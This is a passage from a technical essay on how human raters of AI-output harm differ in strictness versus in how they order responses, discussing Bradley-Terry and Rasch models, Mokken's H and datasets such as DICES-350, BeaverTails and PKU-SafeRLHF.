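|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Black | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| East Asian | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Latinx | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

Latinx raters had the lowest value for sexual content, but the second-highest for violence, after White raters, and tied with the highest group for bias. A general habit of using only part of the scale would have lowered all three values. The cause must therefore relate to sexual content, but it could be either that these raters ranked the sexual images differently or that their strictness varies by topic.

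The other dataset, 107,620 online comments that Kumar and colleagues had people rate for toxicity from 0 to 4, gives weaker support. Groups of raters who said religion was important to them had lower precision areas against the crowd reference. Groups of LGBTQ+ raters showed the same trend, and groups aged 18 to 24 did best on the two measures combined. But Kumar and colleagues had already found that religious raters were more likely to give high toxicity scores. Raters whose scores cluster near the top of the scale lose precision area even when their ordering is perfect, as X and Y do. So the result for religious raters may largely reflect their strictness.

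### What counts as error

Mishra and colleagues also criticize the models that researchers usually fit to ratings, such as the graded response model, which places every response on a common severity scale. In their view, such a model forces each rater's perceptions onto that scale and treats whatever doesn't fit as residual error.

They are right about how these models work. Suppose rater $j$ has a lasting personal view $d_{ij}$ of response $i$, on top of its common severity. The rater then says "unsafe" when

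$$s_i + d_{ij} + e_{ij} > t_j$$

If the rater judges each response only once, the data depend on $d_{ij}$ and $e_{ij}$ only through their sum. A common-scale model treats the whole sum as error. Applied to the three raters in the first example, it would treat R's verdicts that A is unsafe and C is safe as two errors, even if R would give the same verdicts every time. The strictness models that Ford and colleagues and the eye researchers fitted also treat the whole sum as error.

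But the criticism also applies to precision area. Fewer of the responses that a careless rater scores highly will be real violations, and the same is true for a careful rater with a different idea of harm. Researchers who drop the assumption of a common scale no longer impose a shared ordering, but they still can't distinguish a different ordering from noise. To do that, they need repeated judgments or evidence that the remaining disagreement depends on who the rater is and what the content is about.

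### Traits that shift ratings and traits that reorder them

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PLURIHARMS*, looked for evidence of that kind. They had 100 people in the United States rate 150 prompts from 0 to 100 by how much harm an AI system's answer could do if it were helpful and accurate. The example for 0 was asking about the weather in Seattle, and the example for 100 was asking how to traffic children across borders.

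The prompts are a good test of whether people share an ordering, because most aren't clear-cut. Li and colleagues had a language model write eleven versions of each of 5,692 prompts, from harmless to plainly harmful. They then selected 150, deliberately taking 84% from the middle five levels.

The researchers also recorded each rater's demographics, moral values, empathy and familiarity with AI. A trait can affect ratings in two ways, which a simplified version of their model makes clear:

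$$y_{ij} = a_i + b\,x_j + c\,x_j z_i + r_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is rater $j$'s rating of prompt $i$, $a_i$ is the prompt's general harmfulness, $x_j$ is a trait of the rater, $z_i$ is a feature of the prompt, such as how far it involves sexual content, and $r_{ij}$ is the remainder. The gap between rater $j$'s ratings of prompts 1 and 2, leaving out the remainder, is

$$y_{1j} - y_{2j} = a_1 - a_2 + c\,x_j (z_1 - z_2)$$

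The term $b\,x_j$ drops out because it raises or lowers all of a rater's ratings equally. It makes the rater stricter or more lenient but doesn't change how they order the prompts. Only $c$, the interaction between trait and content, can change which prompt a rater considers worse.

Raters' traits alone explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings. People who had experienced more toxicity online gave higher ratings, while more educated, male and liberal raters gave lower ones. Adding interactions among traits, such as education combined with empathy and openness, raised this to 6.9%. Both figures reflect only differences in strictness, because a rater's traits, alone or combined, are the same for every prompt.

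Interactions between traits and content were statistically significant but small. With all variables in standard deviations, the largest coefficient was 0.036, for the effect of a preference for authority and power over universalism and benevolence on how harmful people found sexual content. If two raters are two standard deviations apart on this trait, and two prompts are two standard deviations apart in sexual content, the gap between the prompts' ratings will be 0.036 × 2 × 2, or 0.14 standard deviations, larger for one rater than for the other. If ratings had a standard deviation of 30 points, that would be about 4 points out of 100. This could reverse the order of two prompts that were nearly tied, but of few others.

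Small effects can add up, however. White, straight and liberal raters, and those who put less weight on authority, gave child harm more weight than other raters did, with coefficients between 0.032 and 0.034. Two raters who differed by two standard deviations on all four traits would differ by about 0.53 standard deviations, or 16 points, on the same kind of comparison. Few pairs of raters will differ that much on every trait (liberal raters, for instance, were less likely to be straight).

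A model with prompt features, traits and their interactions explained 30% of the variance, compared with 27.3% for prompt features alone. Some of that gain comes from strictness, so measured traits explain very little of the disagreement about which response is worse. This counts against the idea that demographic groups rank harms very differently, at least among Americans. It is much weaker evidence about individuals, because two people of the same age, education and politics may still disagree about whether fraud is worse than harassment, and no coefficient in the model would capture that.

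### What personalized predictions add

Li and colleagues also tested whether language models could predict individual ratings. They gave a model one person's ratings of 100 prompts and asked it to predict that person's ratings of the other 50. They then repeated the test with the average ratings of the same 100 prompts instead. GPT-4.1 was off by 25.4 points on average with the average ratings and by 19.6 with the person's own. Other models also did better with the person's own ratings, including GPT-5, whose error fell from 25.6 to 19.5.

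Li and colleagues suggest that personalized methods learn how each person weighs the features of harm, but the model could have improved just by learning how strict the person was. If someone rates everything 20 points above average, a model can learn this from their own ratings but not from the averages. Li and colleagues did not compare the model with a prediction that adds the person's usual difference from the average to each prompt's average rating. Only an improvement on that prediction would be evidence that people rank the prompts differently.

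In another, more informative experiment, the researchers gave the model only some of the 100 ratings, chosen either at random or for similarity to the prompt in question. With 10 or 20 of a person's ratings, choosing similar prompts led to better predictions. With average ratings, similarity made no consistent difference. If people differed only in strictness, a person's ratings of unrelated prompts should be about as useful as their ratings of similar ones. The advantage of similar prompts therefore suggests that people also differ in their views on particular kinds of content. This advantage disappeared once the model had 50 ratings, perhaps because a random 50 out of 100 already include plenty of similar prompts.

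### Three psychiatrists

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, a study of AI responses on mental health, makes the most forceful case that experts disagree on principle. After practicing together for 90 minutes, three psychiatrists scored 360 responses from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight criteria, including severity of potential harm, empathy, and how clearly a response stated the limits of AI. Their agreement was poor on every criterion. The paper attributes this to incompatible clinical philosophies and stresses that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm.

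That peak is weaker evidence than it seems. Responses that might reinforce hallucinations produced slightly more disagreement (0.602) than those that might support suicidal thoughts (0.598). The figures are also averages across all eight criteria, so they combine disagreement about harm with disagreement about empathy and practical advice.

Differences in strictness explain most of the study's results at least as well as differences in ordering do. Psychiatrist A gave a higher score than C in 52% of cases and a lower one in 15%. On stating the limits of AI, C gave 92% of the responses a score of 2 because C wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI. A was satisfied if a response recommended professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. C gave a 2 in 96% of the cases where A gave a 4.

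The paper takes the negative Krippendorff's alpha on this criterion (−0.20) as a sign of structured disagreement, in which some raters scored high when others scored low. But a constant gap between raters can make alpha negative even when they rank the responses identically. For example, if one expert gives five responses a 4 and five others a 5, and a second expert gives the first five a 1 and the others a 2, alpha for ordered ratings is about −0.5. A constant gap also lowers the study's main measure of agreement, an intraclass correlation.

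In the scoring guide, a 5 for severity means "no foreseeable harm", and C's average was 4.73, compared with 4.32 for A and 3.94 for B. If C followed the guide, C was the most lenient of the three on harm and the strictest on empathy and the limits of AI, and a single number for C's strictness would misrepresent both. The paper, however, describes C as seeing the most potential harm in the responses, in keeping with C's strictness elsewhere.

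The interviews are better evidence that raters disagree about which response is worse. A first asked whether a response could hurt someone. B worried about a response that was safe but "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat" and doesn't seek help again. Given a cold, cautious response and a warm one with a minor risk, A would probably call the warm one more harmful and B the cold one.

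How often this happened is unclear, because the paper reports no rank correlations between the psychiatrists. The researchers have released the ratings, so others could calculate the correlations, but those involving C would reveal little about harm because so many of C's ratings are tied. C's average severity score of 4.73 means that C gave the top score to at least 73% of the responses.

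## What pairwise comparisons hide and what absolute labels show

Pairwise comparisons seem the natural way to test whether raters agree about which response is worse. They remove differences in strictness, so any remaining disagreement is about ordering or is random error. For the same reason, comparisons usually can't show where any rater's threshold for calling a response unsafe lies.

### How the threshold cancels

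The standard model for comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each item a score and makes the result of a comparison depend only on the difference between two scores. As Hamilton, Tawn and Firth recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023), Zermelo described it in 1928, Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and people have since used it for chess ratings, wine tasting and the development of language models. For harm, the chance that a rater calls response $i$ worse than response $k$ is

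$$P(i \text{ worse than } k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_k)}}$$

where $s_i$ and $s_k$ are the two severities. If they are equal, the chance is 50%. A gap of 1 raises it to 73% and a gap of 3 to 95%.

The same curve can describe absolute labels. If the random error in a judgment follows a logistic distribution, the chance that rater $j$ calls response $i$ unsafe is

$$P(j \text{ calls } i \text{ unsafe}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - t_j)}}$$

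where $t_j$ is the rater's threshold. Researchers who study exams know this as the Rasch model, with a candidate's ability in place of severity and the difficulty of the test in place of the threshold.

Now suppose rater $j$ compares two responses by how far each lies above or below their own threshold. The difference is

$$(s_i - t_j) - (s_k - t_j) = s_i - s_k$$

The threshold has dropped out. Here is what happens with a strict rater and a lenient one:

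| Judgment | Threshold −1 | Threshold +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Calls a response of severity 0 unsafe | 73% | 27% |
| Calls a response of severity 1 unsafe | 88% | 50% |
| Calls the response of severity 1 worse than the one of severity 0 | 73% | 73% |

The two raters label very differently, but their comparisons are statistically identical.

Hamilton and colleagues also describe a derivation by Andrich (1978) that gets the same result from labels alone. Suppose a rater labels both responses and calls exactly one of them unsafe. The chance that it is response $i$ is

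$$\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + e^{s_k}}$$

which is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with no threshold in it. So absolute labels contain information about ordering too, but how much depends on the rater. The strict rater in the table gives the two responses different labels 32% of the time and the lenient one 50% of the time. A rater with a threshold of +5 would do so only about 2% of the time, and would have to label a great many responses before anyone could tell how they order them. Comparisons work equally well for all three.

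### A score without a fixed zero

A kind of data identifies a quantity if enough of that data would determine the quantity's value. Pairwise comparisons don't identify raters' thresholds for calling a response unsafe. They also don't fully identify severity. Shah, Parekh and colleagues point out in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) that adding the same amount to every score leaves every comparison unchanged, so the scores are identifiable only up to a shift.

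Suppose a set of responses has severities between −2 and 2. A pool of raters with thresholds around +10 would accept almost all of them, and a pool with thresholds around −10 would accept almost none. Both pools would produce the same comparisons, so collecting more comparisons would not help tell the pools apart.

The scores still need a zero, so researchers choose a convenient one. Shah and colleagues make the scores add up to zero, which puts zero at the average of the items in the set. Adding twenty very harmful responses would therefore lower the harm scores of all the original responses, even though those responses haven't changed.

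Scores fitted to pairwise comparisons have an arbitrary zero. In *Explaining Human Preferences via Metrics for Structured 3D Reconstruction*, Langerman, Huang and colleagues (2025) had people compare wireframes, which are 3D outlines of buildings, and fitted scores for 27 sources of wireframes. On the usual Bradley-Terry scale, 16 of the 27 sources have negative scores. On the Elo scale, fitted to the same comparisons, only one does. The sign of a score therefore doesn't show whether a source is acceptable. Likewise, when a harm score is learned from comparisons alone, a response can score below zero even if every rater would forbid it.

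### The case for comparisons

For many purposes, losing the threshold is an advantage. Some teachers mark more harshly than others, and in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) favor having teachers pick the better of two pieces of work instead of giving marks. They argue that people are better at relative judgments than at absolute ones. Rankings from comparisons can also stay accurate when many of the judgments are careless. In the researchers' simulations with moderate noise, replacing 30% of the outcomes with random choices had little effect on the ranking.

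Shah and colleagues likewise argue that comparisons avoid raters' biases and their tendencies to score generously or conservatively. They also ran seven experiments, each with 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Some workers gave each item a number and others compared items in pairs. The researchers then turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger. Here are the results for four of the tasks:

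| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Time comparing | Time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

Comparing items was faster and more accurate than scoring them in all seven experiments. The extra errors in scoring probably came from noise in the individual scores. Leniency can't explain them, because the researchers compared each worker's scores only with that worker's other scores, so a worker who scored everything 10 points too high would still have put the items in the right order. Comparing also removes the effect of leniency, but the table doesn't measure that benefit.

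Pairwise comparison may also improve accuracy less for judgments of harm, which are more like judgments of relevance or tagline quality than estimates of the distance between two cities. Relevance and tagline quality have no correct answer, so the researchers counted disagreements as errors. Comparison reduced these by only 5 points for relevance and 2 for tagline quality.

Knowing which response is more harmful doesn't settle whether to allow either one. A company that wants to show users the less harmful of two drafts needs only an ordering, and raters' leniency is a nuisance to it. But even the least harmful draft is dangerous if every draft explains how to build a bomb. A filter that has to pass or block a single response needs a threshold, so its developers have to find out how lenient the raters are.

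Hamilton and colleagues suggest thinking of a comparison between two candidates as a test given to the first, with difficulty equal to the second's ability. By the same logic, an absolute label compares a response with the rater's own private standard, which is never one of the items in a set of ordinary comparisons. Researchers could include it by asking whether a response is worse than the worst one the rater would allow, but that would be asking for an absolute label in different words.

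### When the threshold affects comparisons

The cancellation depends on raters comparing the severities themselves. Suppose they compare some function $f$ of how far each response lies above their threshold. The result then depends on

$$f(s_i - t_j) - f(s_k - t_j)$$

and the threshold drops out for every pair only if $f$ is a straight line. A rater might, for instance, count only the harm above their threshold and treat everything below it as zero. With a threshold of 0, this rater sees a gap of 1 between responses of severity 1 and 2, and picks the worse one 73% of the time. With a threshold of 3, the same rater sees no gap and picks at random.

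In the extreme case, a rater cares only about whether each response is safe or unsafe. This rater always calls an unsafe response worse than a safe one, and chooses at random when both are safe or both are unsafe. Enough of these comparisons reveal the threshold, because it separates two groups of responses within which the rater's choices are random. If P and Q compared responses this way, P would distinguish only A from the rest and Q would distinguish only E, so their thresholds would be obvious.

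Langerman and colleagues asked 18 people, 11 of them professional 3D modelers, which of two wireframes was closer to a correct one, and allowed the answer "equal". The raters tended to treat all wireframes below some level of quality as equally bad, because a modeler can repair a wireframe that is nearly right but would find it easier to start from scratch than to fix a very bad one. The comparisons therefore contain some information about which wireframes the raters considered usable.

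The raters also differed in how readily they called poor wireframes equal, and this accounts for much of their disagreement. They formed two groups, one of which often answered "equal" for poor wireframes while the other tried to pick a winner. Average agreement was about 80% across all raters and 85% within each group (a clear choice against an "equal" counted as half agreement). When the researchers left out the "equal" answers, agreement rose to 90% and the two groups disappeared. Langerman and colleagues explain the groups mainly by what the raters looked at, since one seemed to care more about edges and the other about corners. But if that were the main difference, the groups should have remained when the raters made clear choices. (Agreement would have risen somewhat in any case, because leaving out ties removes many of the hardest pairs.)

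A rater's "equal" doesn't directly show where their threshold is, because a rater who says it often may simply dislike guessing. The researchers first tried a more direct method that included an absolute label. Raters sorted three wireframes at a time and marked whether the best one was acceptable. This took much longer, and the order of the second and third was unreliable, so the researchers switched to simple pairs and lost the acceptability marks.

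Comparisons of harmful text may show a similar pattern at the other end of the scale. Jigsaw found that people often choose at random when neither of two comments is toxic. Both comments may fall below the raters' thresholds, or they may simply be equally harmless. If thresholds are the cause, lenient raters should start choosing at random at higher severities than strict raters do. Testing this requires absolute labels to identify which raters are lenient.

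### Nested sets and crossings

Absolute labels show how often each rater says "unsafe", which comparisons do not. They also let us test whether raters share an ordering. If two raters share an ordering and make no random errors, the responses that the lenient one flags are all among those that the strict one flags, as Q's are among P's.

Suppose instead that only rater 1 flags response $i$ and only rater 2 flags response $k$. On a shared ordering without errors, the first fact means that

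$$t_1 < s_i \le t_2$$

and the second that

$$t_2 < s_k \le t_1$$

No choice of thresholds can explain such a pair of responses, called a crossing, because rater 1's threshold would have to be both lower and higher than rater 2's.

The test can rule out a shared ordering, but nested sets don't prove that raters have one. Q and R also have nested sets, though they order three of the ten pairs differently.

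Crossings don't prove that raters order responses differently either, because random error also causes them. When the raters with thresholds of −1 and +1 judge a response of severity 0, there is a 7% chance that the lenient rater flags it and the strict one doesn't, even though they share an ordering.

Repeat labels can tell the two causes apart, much as repeated comparisons can. If all four labels in a crossing were coin flips, the crossing would reappear only one time in 16. The repeats should come long enough after the first labels for raters to have forgotten them, but raters' views can change during a long gap. The 3D raters gave the same answer to 89.4% of repeated pairs. Langerman and colleagues attributed the rest partly to mistakes and partly to preferences that changed during the work, which they had noticed in themselves.

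### Counting crossings against chance

Researchers who design questionnaires have a measure for nearly the same problem. In a Guttman scale, as *The Attitudes to Ageing Questionnaire* explains, anyone who agrees with a strong statement should also agree with every milder one. A person who agrees with the strong statement but not the milder one has made a Guttman error. Mokken's method allows some errors and measures them with a coefficient called $H$ (Loevinger's $H$, strictly speaking). *A latent trait approach to measuring HIV/AIDS related stigma in healthcare professionals* defines it as

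$$H = 1 - \frac{\text{observed errors}}{\text{errors expected by chance}}$$

With two raters, the raters take the place of the statements and the responses take the place of the people. An error is a response that the lenient rater flags and the strict one doesn't. If the lenient rater flags a share $p_L$ of $N$ responses and the strict one flags a share $p_S$, the expected number of errors by chance is $N p_L (1 - p_S)$.

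Here are three pairs of raters who each label 100 responses:

| Pair | Flags per rater | Flagged by both | Flagged only by the lenient rater | Kappa | $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 and 20 | 20 | 0 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Second | 60 and 20 | 16 | 4 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Third | 40 and 40 | 30 | 10 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Neither rater in the third pair is more lenient, so either can be treated as the lenient one. This pair has the highest kappa, but it also has crossings, because each rater flags 10 responses that the other passes. The first pair has no crossings, and its low kappa is entirely due to different thresholds. $H$ measures only the part of the disagreement that different thresholds can't explain.

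*Development of an international scale of socio-economic position based on household assets* gives the usual reading of $H$ for a whole scale: 0.3 to 0.4 is weak, 0.4 to 0.5 is medium, and 0.5 or above is the top band. These are conventions for questionnaires, not standards for harm ratings. $H$ also depends on which responses are rated. If they were all equally severe, the labels would vary independently and $H$ would be about 0, even if the raters shared the same ordering. A low $H$ for a set of borderline responses is therefore weak evidence against a shared ordering.

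A high $H$ also doesn't show that raters keep the same order of strictness at every level of harm, so researchers have to check this separately. *Measuring What Matters in Trial Operations* describes a stricter version of Mokken's model that requires items to keep the same order at every level of the trait. For raters, this would mean that whoever is strictest about mild responses is also strictest about grave ones.

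### 350 conversations that every rater labeled

Most safety datasets are unsuitable for this test because only a few raters label each response, and any two raters have few responses in common. DICES-350 is an exception because every rater labeled all 350 of its conversations, in which people tried to get a chatbot to say something unsafe. *DICES Dataset* (2023) lists 123 raters, 19 of whom the researchers flagged as unreliable. *GRASP* (2023), an analysis of how groups of raters disagree, uses the remaining 104.

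*Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) used labels from 112 of the raters. Each rater judged the chatbot's responses on five criteria: harm, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and polarization. A conversation counted as unsafe if it failed any of them. Movva and colleagues correlated each rater's labels with the share of all raters who called each conversation unsafe. The median correlation was 0.51, and half of the raters were between 0.44 and 0.58. When the researchers split the raters randomly into two halves, the average labels from each half correlated at 0.95.

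The second figure makes it possible to estimate how closely two individual raters agree. If the average correlation between two raters is $r$, the averages of two groups of 56 should correlate at

$$\frac{56r}{1 + 55r}$$

Setting this equal to 0.95 gives an $r$ of about 0.25. As a check, if $r$ is 0.25, a single rater should correlate with the overall average at about 0.50 and a group of three at about 0.71. Movva and colleagues found 0.51 and 0.72. So the crowd as a whole is very consistent, although any two members agree only slightly.

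A correlation of 0.25 looks bad for the idea of a shared ordering, but whether it is depends on how much the raters' unsafe rates differ. Like kappa, a correlation can't be high when one rater flags many more conversations than another, even if their sets are perfectly nested. $H$ equals the actual correlation divided by the highest one that the two rates allow:

| Unsafe rates | Highest possible correlation | $H$ if the correlation is 0.25 |
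|---|---|---|
| 30% and 30% | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 20% and 40% | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| 15% and 45% | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 10% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.75 |

The correlations don't show how much raters differ in the number of conversations they flag. If most raters flag about the same number, the sets they flag are barely more nested than chance would make them. If the numbers vary widely, the same correlation is compatible with a largely shared ordering. Movva and colleagues mention earlier work on DICES in which white men were more likely than others to call conversations safe, so rates do differ, but a difference between groups is weak evidence of how much individuals vary. The labels are public, and counting each rater's flags would be simple and would do more to settle the question than another measure of overall agreement.

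Two other comparisons on DICES are easier to interpret. *DICES Dataset* reports that the "gold" rater, whose labels serve as a reference, called 30% of all conversations unsafe when the crowd called them safe, and that the reverse happened in 4%. The gold rater's unsafe rate is therefore 26 points higher, so the two must disagree on at least 26% of conversations. They disagree on 34%, so the difference in strictness accounts for most of the disagreement. The gold rater also called unsafe most of the conversations that the crowd called unsafe.

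Differences in strictness explain little of the disagreement between GPT-4 and the human majority. GPT-4 called 27 conversations safe that most people had called unsafe, and 21 unsafe that most people had called safe. Overall, it called only six fewer conversations unsafe than the majority did, which accounts for 6 of the 48 disagreements. The other 42 are split evenly between the two directions.

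These disagreements follow a pattern, so they are unlikely to be random errors. In 17 of the 27 conversations that only the people flagged, a user had asked for advice, for example on medical or legal matters, and the chatbot had given an innocuous answer. In 15 of the 21 that only GPT-4 flagged, the chatbot had made a biased remark that people didn't find harmful, such as a positive stereotype, or had failed to condemn a user's hateful remark. GPT-4 scored on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted 3 or more as unsafe. A different cutoff would make GPT-4 flag more conversations or fewer, but it couldn't remove both kinds of disagreement at once.

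GPT-4 and people might rank pieces of advice alike and rank biased remarks alike, but have different thresholds for each, and their labels would cross in the same way. The crossing therefore doesn't show that they order the conversations differently in general. Human raters' labels can cross for the same reason when one failed criterion makes a conversation unsafe. If one person is strict about bias and another about misinformation, each will flag conversations that the other passes. *GRASP* uses the same rule. Researchers who want to test for a shared ordering should therefore test each criterion separately as well as the combined label.

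### Two datasets with both kinds of judgment

DICES has no comparisons. BeaverTails has both comparisons and labels, but the rankings depend on the labels because every safe answer must rank above every unsafe one. An answer counted as unsafe if it was risky in any of 14 categories of harm, and an average of 3.34 workers labeled each answer. Workers could already see each answer's label when they ranked it, though they could flag a label they thought was wrong and rank the answer by their own view.

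Under the ranking rule, the threshold for calling an answer unsafe still affects the comparisons, because the earlier labels decide every mixed pair (one safe answer and one unsafe). This changes the meaning of the 60.91% agreement on harmlessness comparisons that Ji and colleagues report. Agreement on helpfulness, where the rule doesn't apply, was 62.39%. If workers accepted the labels they saw, they would agree on every mixed pair, and if they guessed on the rest, they would agree on half of those. Overall agreement would then reach 60.91% with only 22% of the pairs mixed. If the labels were spread at random among the answers, about 49% of pairs would be mixed.

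So the labels alone could produce all the agreement on comparisons beyond chance, and the figure is no evidence that workers ranked the safe answers, or the unsafe ones, in the same order. The figure is also surprisingly low, given that the rule settles some of the pairs in advance. Most answers to the same prompt may have had the same label, or workers may often have overridden the labels. Separate agreement figures for pairs with different labels and pairs with the same label would clear this up.

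A successor dataset, *PKU-SAFERLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025), adds severity levels for unsafe answers. Working jointly, 28 annotators and an AI system labeled 265,000 answers as safe or unsafe and rated the harm in the unsafe ones as minor, moderate or severe. Minor harm can be put right without outside help, moderate harm needs the authorities or professionals, and severe harm needs a national or international response. The dataset also includes comparisons for 166,800 pairs of answers.

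The comparisons are useful because the levels are coarse. Of the unsafe answers, 72.5% are moderate, so two picked at random have the same level about 56% of the time, and only a comparison can then show which is worse. The paper reports higher consistency from the joint process than in BeaverTails. That may make the labels better for training, but it doesn't necessarily mean people agree more. If annotators see the same AI judgment before they give their own, they can become more consistent without changing how they would judge harm by themselves.

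The researchers also train a cost model, which gives each answer a harm score and treats zero as the safety line. People separately graded some answers for safety, and the model's zero fell between the grades that counted as unsafe and those that counted as safe. The safety labels put the zero there, because training penalized the model for scoring a harmful answer below zero or a harmless one above it. The researchers take the result as a success for a model trained with a ranking loss, but ranking can't have set the zero, since adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. The model has a single safety line for all 28 annotators because the training data record whether an answer was labeled harmful but not who labeled it.

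## Estimating a separate threshold for each rater

If a dataset records who gave each label, researchers can estimate a threshold for each rater instead of a single threshold for everyone. The simplest method is to compare a rater's labels with an expert's. Without an expert's labels, researchers have to estimate the severity of the responses and the raters' thresholds together.

### Comparing a rater with an expert

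A rater may mislabel posts because they can't tell harmful ones from harmless ones, or because they can but have an unusual threshold for calling a post harmful. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. In 2021, *Fairness On The Ground* proposed applying it to the people who label posts for Facebook. Under the proposal, an expert in the written policy also labels some of the posts, and the expert's labels are treated as correct.

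The model assumes that each post gives the labeler an impression of harm. Impressions of harmless posts follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Impressions of violating posts follow a curve of the same width with mean $d'$, so a large $d'$ means good discrimination. The labeler flags a post when the impression exceeds a threshold $t$, which psychologists call the criterion. If the labeler flags a share $F$ of the harmless posts and misses a share $M$ of the violations, then

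$$t = \Phi^{-1}(1 - F), \qquad d' = t - \Phi^{-1}(M)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve.

The paper also works out which trade-off would justify a labeler's threshold. If a share $\phi$ of all posts are violations, the labeler acts as if missing one violation were as bad as wrongly removing $c$ harmless posts, where

$$c = \frac{1 - \phi}{\phi} \, e^{-t d' + d'^2/2}$$

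Here are two invented labelers, with violations making up 10% of posts:

| Labeler | Harmless posts flagged | Violations missed | $t$ | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20% | 10% | 0.84 | 2.12 | 14.4 |
| Lenient | 5% | 32% | 1.64 | 2.11 | 2.6 |

They are equally good at telling the two kinds of post apart, and nearly all the difference between them is in the threshold.

*Fairness On The Ground* prefers this method to directly comparing error rates, because error rates depend on how many easy posts there are. Nobody flags "Happy birthday!", so adding many such greetings lowers the share of harmless posts that each labeler wrongly flags. But the greetings also distort the estimated threshold. Suppose they double the number of harmless posts and the strict labeler flags none of them. $F$ falls to 10%, $t$ rises to 1.28, and $c$ rises from 14.4 to 18, although the labeler hasn't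 changed. The paper acknowledges that its estimates will be wrong if posts fall into three groups (clearly harmless, clearly violating and ambiguous), as a lot of online content does.

The method also relies on the expert's own threshold, so if the expert is lenient, ordinary labelers will look strict. That is acceptable to a company that wants its labelers to apply a written policy as its expert does. The method is less useful for finding out whether raters rank responses in the same order, since the expert's verdicts don't show which violations are worse.

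### One threshold per rater

Researchers can do without the expert if several raters label the same responses. The chance that rater $j$ calls response $i$ unsafe is then

$$P(j \text{ calls } i \text{ unsafe}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j (s_i - t_j)}}$$

where $a_j$, the rater's discrimination, is the only addition to the earlier formula for absolute labels. At the threshold the chance is 50% for every rater. One unit above it, the chance is 62% for a rater with a discrimination of 0.5 and 88% for one with a discrimination of 2.

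Say two raters with a discrimination of 1 label many equally severe responses, and one flags 80% of them while the other flags 40%. The odds of a flag are 4 to 1 for the first rater and 2 to 3 for the second. In this model, the natural logarithm of the odds (the logit) equals $s_i - t_j$, so

$$t_2 - t_1 = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} - \ln\frac{0.4}{0.6} = 1.39 + 0.41 = 1.79$$

The severity cancels, and the second rater's threshold is 1.79 logits higher. If both raters had a discrimination of 2, the same flag rates would put their thresholds only 0.90 apart.

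This shortcut fails when the responses differ in severity. Suppose half the responses have a severity of −2 and half have a severity of +2, and two raters have thresholds of 0 and 1.79. The raters will flag 50% and 29% of the responses, and the shortcut will give a gap of 0.91 between their thresholds, about half the true gap of 1.79. The full model avoids this error by estimating a severity for each response.

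If every rater has the same discrimination, this is the Rasch model again. *Models*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the sufficiency of sum scores as one reason the Rasch model is special. If raters label the same responses, the number of responses a rater flags therefore contains all the information in the labels about that rater's threshold. P and R in the first example both flag four responses out of five, so the Rasch model gives them the same threshold, even though P passes only A and R passes only C. When discrimination can vary, the estimates also depend on which responses a rater flags, and R will tend to get a lower discrimination than P. A low discrimination may therefore mean that a rater is careless or that they order the responses differently, which is Mishra and colleagues' complaint about common-scale models.

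### Ratings with several steps

The graded response model estimates a rater's threshold for each step of a scale:

$$P(y_{ij} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j (s_i - t_{jk})}}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is rater $j$'s rating of response $i$, and $t_{jk}$ is the severity at which that rater has a 50% chance of giving a rating of $k$ or higher. If a developer later counts ratings of 3 and above as unsafe, the rater's threshold for "unsafe" is $t_{j3}$. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) mention in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* that other researchers already use a graded response model to check how reliable language models are as judges.

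With 20 raters and a five-step scale, the graded response model has 80 thresholds and 20 discriminations to estimate. The many-facet Rasch model replaces them with 20 strictness values and four steps that all the raters share. It also allows for several questions about each response, such as whether it is insulting and whether it encourages violence:

$$\ln \frac{P(y_{imj} = k)}{P(y_{imj} = k-1)} = s_i - q_m - t_j - \tau_k$$

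The left side is the logarithm of the odds that rater $j$ gives $k$ instead of $k-1$ on question $m$. On the right, $q_m$ is how hard it is to get a high rating on that question, $t_j$ is the rater's overall threshold and $\tau_k$ is the extra difficulty of that step. A rater whose $t_j$ is 1 higher is more lenient by 1 logit at every step and on every question. (Papers on these models often call $t_j$ the rater's "severity". In hate-speech research, a "severe" rater in that sense is slow to call a comment hateful, and so is lenient.)

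The savings depend on strong assumptions. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026) point out in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* that the standard model assumes all raters are equally consistent and all questions discriminate equally well, and that both assumptions may be unrealistic.

The partial credit model keeps the equal discrimination but gives each rater their own steps. For a single question,

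$$\ln \frac{P(y_{ij} = k)}{P(y_{ij} = k-1)} = s_i - t_{jk}$$

The threshold $t_{jk}$ is now the severity at which the rater is equally likely to give $k$ and $k-1$. Here is why separate steps can matter, for two invented raters on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Rater | Step to 2 | Step to 3 | Step to 4 | Step to 5 | Likeliest rating at severity −2 | Likeliest rating at severity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
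| U | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| V | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 5 |

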